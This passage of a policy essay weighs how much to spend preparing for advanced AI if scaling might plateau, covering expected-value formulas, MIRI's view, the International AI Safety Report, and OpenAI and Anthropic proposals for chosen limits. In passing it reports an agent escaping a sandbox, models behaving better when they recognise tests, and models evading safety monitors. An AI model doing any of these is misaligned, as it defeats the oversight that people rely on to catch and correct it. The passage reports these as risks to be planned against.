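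Greater confidence in a limit does little to reduce how much is worth spending on preparation until that confidence is close to certainty. Going from 20% to 30% confidence lowers the amount by an eighth, whereas going from 80% to 90% halves it. Someone who puts the chance of a limit at 60% should therefore still be willing to spend 40% as much as someone who is sure there won't be one.

### How the four conditions combine

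A p of 80% is hard to reach because a limit has to exist, apply to every route to progress, fall below the dangerous level of capability, and last. If each condition has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. With p at 24% and r at 10%, preparation is worth up to 7.6% of L.

The conditions are probably not independent. If AI is much harder than it looks, progress is more likely to stop, to stop on every route, to stop early and to stay stopped. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is that hard, and that each condition has a 95% chance of holding if it is and a 45% chance if it isn't. Each condition still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is 43%, higher than if they were independent, because they tend to hold together. If they always held or failed together, the chance would be 70%, which is the maximum because all four can't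 be more likely to hold than any one of them.

Some limits would meet one condition at the expense of another. A shortage of investment might slow every route that needs compute, but it could end when investors changed their minds. A physical barrier would last, but it probably lies far above the dangerous level. These trade-offs push the combined chance of meeting every condition back down. Even if that chance were 70%, preparation that prevents a tenth of the loss would be worth 3% of L. For hacking, OpenAI says a model has already reached its highest warning level, so a limit below that level is no longer possible.

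### Objections to the calculation

Preparation has downsides beyond the money spent on it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, each year that preparation delays it would mean a great many preventable deaths. Strict rules can also concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to comply. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credit competition between developers with helping to prevent that concentration. People who work on future dangers also have less time for present harms, such as fake sexual images. In one ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made such images of them.

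All of these costs belong in c, and they are much larger for some measures than for others. A two-year halt would forgo a lot of medical progress, while a duty to report incidents would forgo almost none and would also help with present harms. Some safety work may speed up the benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of where AI researchers around the world agree, cites business surveys and research finding that safety concerns have become a leading obstacle to adopting AI. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each measure, and some will fail it.

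A more serious problem is that a large enough L can justify anything. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a limit, and a proposed measure has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people if the limit fails. The expected benefit is 80 lives, which would justify considerable expense, yet nobody could tell whether the true chance was one in a million or one in a trillion. An oppressive measure might also do enormous and permanent harm, and the same reasoning would count just as heavily against it. It is sensible to redo the calculation with a modest loss, such as Amodei's botnet, and to ask for evidence that the measure works. Monitoring and security can pass that test, but a measure fails it if its only justification is a guess multiplied by the value of all future generations.

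### Waiting for clearer evidence

The remaining objection is that even if the danger is real, we should wait to act until it is clear that progress is continuing. Waiting has advantages. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria.

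Early rules can also rely on the wrong measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than that to train, so that threshold alone would have missed them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are risky, but it also lets the European Commission designate models on other grounds.

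Caputo argues that a limit on pretraining can leave people less safe than before. If pretraining stalls while reasoning and other methods keep improving models, laws tied to pretraining become less effective just as new risks appear.

Waiting is safe only if the time between clear evidence of continued progress and the arrival of a dangerous capability is longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away, observers need six months to be sure that progress is continuing, and preparation takes four years. If preparation starts only once they are sure, it will finish 18 months after the capability arrives.

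A law can realistically take four years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Rules can also be undone. President Trump revoked the US order on his first day back in office. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes politics as slow compared with AI, noting that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers.

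Research can take even longer, and nobody can schedule a discovery. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the alignment of very capable AI for about two decades and thinks the field is nowhere near a solution.

The warning may also come late. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

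Waiting is still reasonable for measures that are expensive and quick to start. A government can draft a law, hire evaluators and agree on reporting rules years before it needs them, then delay the expensive parts. This preparation shortens the four years without committing anyone to a halt.

### Two views that reject reliance on a limit

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress has no reason to stop at human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, but a developer who wants ten times the computing power can connect ten times as many chips.

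This is a strong argument against a ceiling at human level, but a weaker one about when AI will reach that level, because Go's clear rules and automatic score make it far better suited to reinforcement learning than most human work is. MIRI says it is uncertain about timing but would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still 20 years away.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That figure rests less on the lack of a ceiling than on the claim that developers can't reliably give such a system the right goals. Amodei disagrees and believes that people can build AI safely. MIRI expects alignment research to prevent little of the loss under present methods, so r in the formula is small for research and large only for stopping development. MIRI therefore asks governments to halt development,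 while others who take the danger seriously ask for more testing and more time.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are much more cautious in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They consider a plateau by 2030 plausible, so they don't assume either that one will happen or that it won't. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from more than 30 countries, and it makes no policy recommendations.

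The report uses four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In the first, progress stagnates. In the second, it continues more slowly than in recent years because reasoning models generalise less well than developers hoped, investors see lower returns, and chips, data and energy run short. The historical parallel is antibiotics, which researchers discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then more slowly once they had found the easy ones.

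In the third scenario, AI keeps improving at its recent pace, as computer chips did for five decades under Moore's law. By 2030, it can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, AI speeds up its own development and matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Progress in this scenario resembles that of DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

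The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, and 2026 has looked more like the third and fourth scenarios than the first. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons on METR's tasks would reach a working month by mid-2028. AI will probably take longer to reach that horizon on ordinary professional work, which is messier than those tasks.

Policymakers face what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty makes "contingency planning across multiple scenarios essential". That rules out both relying on a limit and planning as if rapid progress were certain.

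Defence in depth is the practice of layering several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. If the same trick defeats all three, as many as one in ten could get through. A natural limit on scaling could serve as one more layer, but it is the only layer that nobody can test or repair.

### Limits that people choose

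People can set a chosen limit below a dangerous level, move it when they learn more and lift it when safeguards are ready, none of which they can do with a natural limit. But a chosen limit works only if developers agree to it and keep to it, while a natural limit applies, without inspectors, to everyone who uses the same methods. In late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed several chosen limits.

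#### OpenAI's proposals

Pachocki suggested in November that developers adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. In Kaplan's summary, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not give the level of the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

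OpenAI argues that companies have to follow the same rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

#### Objections to loss as a yardstick

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but objects to using them as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out his three objections.

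The measure doesn't account for capability gained through reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

A developer could also easily game the limit by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker.

Finally, Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica also mentions the concern in Anthropic's post that companies could spend the time under a cap looking for better ways to train models.

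O'Shei (2026) adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to real systems. He would rather test agents in isolated environments, for example to see whether they stay within their permissions.

These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using other measures too. Training compute, the alternative regulators know best, is worse in one important way, because a compute limit misses the improvement when a company learns to train a better model with the same compute, while a loss limit usually captures it. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who prefers loss for this reason, and Cotra, also of METR, called loss a natural measure to set limits around.

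#### Anthropic's proposals

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders can't test unreleased models. His measures have weaknesses too. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research rely heavily on judgement.

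Amodei's plan from September has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help because some forms of coordination between competitors face legal obstacles. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would also require risk assessments and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

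Under one such speed limit, a company would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This wouldn't cap how capable models become, but it would give people time to examine each model before using it to help build the next. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

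Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a slower race could help the leader stay ahead. Putting evaluators inside the companies would only partly address this objection, because a company that invites evaluators can also restrict what they publish. A law that applied to every developer, enforced by a regulator, would address it better.

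Any such law also has to define what it limits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider capping the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but would leave no compute free for safety work. They propose exempting some safety research and product work, and would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than let a company relabel capability research as something else.

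### A plan that allows for a plateau

People who expect a plateau and people who don't could still agree on much of a plan, because many measures are useful in either case. The formula so far has assumed that preparation is worthless if the limit holds. If it would instead bring a benefit B, the condition becomes

c < (1 − p) × r × L + p × B

With L at 100, p at 80% and r at 10%, preparation was worth up to 2. If the same measure would also bring a benefit of 3 during a plateau, it is worth up to 4.4, and most of that value comes from the case where progress stops. Fixing software flaws and replacing weak cryptography would help during a plateau because today's models will still exist. Better reporting by developers, which the Singapore Consensus recommends that governments establish, would also help, because it helps researchers study the risks of existing models and would help show whether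 a plateau was real.

Other measures make sense only if models keep improving. A plan can tie these measures to triggers agreed in advance, as in the hypothetical example below.

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| A model evades safety monitors in tests | The developer stops using it internally until the monitors catch it |
| AI doubles the pace of AI research | New models go through a waiting period before they help with research |
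| The best scores meet the agreed criteria for a plateau | Funders stop expanding work on abilities that no model has yet |
| A new model then clearly beats the old record | That work resumes within a month |

Anthropic has already declared that a level like the second one has been met, based on the models it expects to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* could also supply figures for the triggers. It gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. The compute figures would help distinguish a company that has run out of ideas from one that is using its chips for something else.

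The plan also needs fixed review dates, perhaps every six months, so that no one has to argue for a review before it happens. At each review, the people responsible would estimate p again. If they start with a 20% chance that progress has stopped and give each of the other three conditions a 70% chance, p is about 7%. With r at 10%, preparation is then worth up to 9.3% of L.

Six months then pass without a new record. If a gap that long is certain once progress has stopped and has a 5% chance otherwise, the probability that progress has stopped rises from 20% to 83%. But p rises only to 29%, because the gap is weak evidence about whether the stop covers every route, came early enough or will last. Preparation is still worth up to 7.1% of L, so the reviewers should cut spending by less than a quarter.

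If the gap lasted two years and auditors found nothing better inside the companies, the reviewers might reasonably be 95% sure that progress had stopped and 90% sure of each of the other conditions. The worthwhile cost would then fall to 3.1% of L, a third of its starting value. The reviewers could then move money and staff to other problems, while keeping enough evaluators to notice if progress resumed.
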